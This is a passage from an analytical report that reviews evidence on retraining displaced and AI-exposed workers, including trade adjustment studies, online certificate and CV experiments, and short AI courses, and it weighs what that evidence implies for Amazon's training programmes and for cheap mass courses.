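The best-known evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with other unemployed people. After four years, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the pay they missed while training. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports the result as a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, including the cost of the services. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues warned that four years might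 be too short, that the recession could have distorted the results, and that the two groups might have differed in unobserved ways.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a natural experiment to deal with the last problem. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved far more cases than others. Cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who had lenient investigators with workers who had strict ones. Using Census data on 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval led to $50,000 more in earnings over ten years. According to Leibenluft, participants gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained.

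Hyman's result is probably more reliable, since it covers ten years and uses a more comparable control group. The studies disagree partly because one that stops after four years counts all the lost pay but misses most of the gain. However, the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, which suggests that longer courses have more lasting effects.

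The programme also paid people an income while they trained, for up to two and a half years under its 2009 rules. Amazon's free courses don't include an income, so a laid-off employee would have to live on severance pay, savings or unemployment benefits during a long course.

### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

Newer studies use records from the same federal system that Mathematica evaluated. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who received training with similar people who only got help looking for work. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter by 2022 to 2024. Most of the growth in that gain came from people moving into jobs less exposed to AI, and a smaller part came from more courses in skills that complement AI.

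In the first version of the study, people who trained for AI-heavy occupations had earnings gains 29% smaller than those of AI-exposed workers who chose more general training, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). If that is right, a laid-off recruiter might do better with Amazon's teaching or nursing credentials than with a course on AI.

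A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, which is large for a voucher worth about $2,500, and the estimate may be too high. The researchers matched people on characteristics they could observe, but those who signed up for training may have been more determined than those who did not. The first version also found that the gains came mainly from the most recent years in its data, when employers were competing hard for staff, whereas office workers in late 2026 face a weaker job market.

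Jacobs and Canedy are less optimistic. They examined 23 million periods of participation in the federal programmes and found that 27% of people went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Their results probably overstate the programmes' success, because their measure leaves out people with no earnings afterwards. Only about 5% of participants received any retraining, so the results are mostly evidence about job-search help. The study also measures how routine people's work was, which matters for older kinds of automation but is a poor guide to AI.

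Some workers need this help much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, counted 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations whose workers are relatively well placed to change jobs, while 6.1 million were poorly placed, concentrated in clerical and administrative work. Amazon's laid-off engineers are probably in the better-placed group and many of its administrative assistants in the poorly placed one.

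### Free online courses and short AI courses

The best evidence on online certificates comes from an experiment on Coursera, a large course platform. In *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, Athey and Palikot (2024) studied more than 800,000 people who had just finished a technology or business course and who came from developing countries or had no degree. A random half got reminders to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile and an easier way to do it.

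The reminders raised the share of people who reported a new job within about a year from 17% to 18%, among the roughly 40,000 whose profiles the researchers could check. That is a good gain from a couple of notifications. But everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so the result shows the value of displaying a certificate, not of taking the course.

Many learners also seem to drop out of online courses. One of Coursera's reminders congratulated people by telling them that only a certain percentage of learners finish the course they had just completed. Amazon could publish completion rates for its cloud courses, but comparing people who finish with people who give up would not measure a course's effect, because those who finish are likely to be more determined.

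Employers appear to value AI skills. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. Adding a certificate usually made little difference. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, for whom a university certificate raised the chance by up to 25 points compared with having no AI skills. The participants made these choices on a screen, not for real interviews, and the advantage would shrink if most candidates listed the same skills.

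Trials of short AI courses have so far measured outcomes other than employment. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave some of 388 employees at a large US retailer brief training that presented AI as a thinking partner. The training was linked to higher quality only among the best documents. Requiring pairs of employees to use AI together was linked to fewer and worse documents. In Massachusetts, Li and McDonough (2025), in *Generative AI, Digital Skills, and Mental Wellbeing*, planned to test whether adding AI to a basic digital course improves learning and wellbeing.

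Two trials still under way come closer to measuring whether training leads to jobs. *Using Generative AI Well* is testing a 90-minute workshop for Swiss school students and will track what they do after compulsory school. It is due to end in December 2028. *AI Integration in Hiring* gives some job applicants AI training and runs until the end of 2027.

In March 2026, without waiting for the results, the US Labor Department launched a free course that sends short AI lessons by text message for seven days (House, 2026, *New AI Course from DOL Targets Broad Workforce Readiness*). Michigan Public reported that labour advocates doubted the course was effective training.

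### What this means for Amazon's programmes

None of these trials tested an Amazon programme, and some are much closer matches than others:

| What Amazon funds | Closest evidence | How close | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid degrees and certificates | Studies of college places; industry training trials | Fairly close on courses, less so on students | Large gains from some courses, little from others |
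| Apprenticeships | Year Up; federal records | Fairly close | Good pay rises for a small number of people |
| Free online courses | Coursera and CV experiments | Close on certificates, distant on learning | A small average gain at most |
| School programmes | Trials of adult training | Distant | Some early knowledge; effect on jobs unknown |

For prepaid tuition, which course an employee chooses probably matters most. Katz and colleagues cite high returns to nursing and similar community college courses that admitted students by lottery, and to four-year public universities. Returns to for-profit colleges were low and possibly negative. Career Choice could therefore produce excellent results for an employee who trains as a nurse and poor results for one who picks a weak certificate.

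Career Choice students also differ from most people in the trials because they already have jobs. They lose less pay by studying, but they have to fit courses around shifts. Some would have studied anyway, as many people in the federal trial did without programme money. Amazon's tuition leaves those students with more money or less debt, but it doesn't increase the number of people who train as nurses or technicians.

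Like Year Up, Amazon's mechatronics apprenticeship combines classes with work at an employer. Jacobs and Canedy also found that apprenticeships had the best outcomes in the federal records. However, employers choose their apprentices, so part of that success may reflect whom they chose. Amazon reports a pay rise of roughly 55% for its own apprentices, but that figure has no comparison group either, and the gain due to the apprenticeship is probably smaller.

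Computer science lessons for children are the hardest to judge, because most pupils are years away from their first full-time job and many will never work in technology. A trial that found higher pay among adult job seekers provides almost no evidence about how the lessons affect children.

### The argument over cheap mass courses

The case for cheap courses depends on how many people they reach. At Per Scholas's cost of $4,459 a person, the $1.5 billion that Amazon has left after Career Choice would train about 336,000 people. If they all did as well as Per Scholas's participants, they would earn a total of $9.6 billion more over five years. Free courses for 49.5 million people would match that if learners gained an average of $195 each over the same period. That would happen, for example, if one learner in 100 earned $3,900 a year more and the other 99 gained nothing.

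That doesn't seem impossible, and Amazon probably could not find 336,000 suitable applicants and enough good providers anyway. Small programmes can also fail by leaving most people out. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, while fewer than 50,000 people a year entered training through the trade programme between 2004 and 2006. Anyone can take a free course on the day they lose their job, without an application or an investigation.

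One argument against the training is that it takes up learners' time. If each of the 49.5 million people spends ten hours on a course, and values an hour at $15, the time costs them $150 each, five times what Amazon spends per person. Much of that time would be wasted if most people gave up before learning anything useful. Athey and Palikot also cite research showing that people who take online courses are mostly well educated and often already have good jobs, so the gains may go to those who need them least.

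Cheap courses are also a poor match for what laid-off workers lose. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of the loss to having to accept a lower-paid job afterwards, and argues that even the government's retraining budgets were too small to make up much of it. In *(404) Job Not Found*, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) describe workers who take online AI courses to get a foot in the door but find short-term, low-wage work.

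Some trainees may also get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, for instance because a certificate helped them get the interview. In that case, the total number of jobs stays the same. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which people who got help with job hunting took jobs from other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where employers were short of staff.

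Free courses are probably still worth offering, because they cost Amazon so little and are voluntary. But they are a poor substitute for longer training, and Amazon could not easily show that they had worked, because an average gain of $39 a year would be too small for an ordinary trial to detect. Some of the money might do more good if it paid for advice on which course to take and which jobs to apply for. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for an instructor, the extra 27 minutes of individual help in the federal trial would cost $18. The workshops and other support would add to that, but this kind of help was the only one in these trials that was both fairly cheap and clearly effective.
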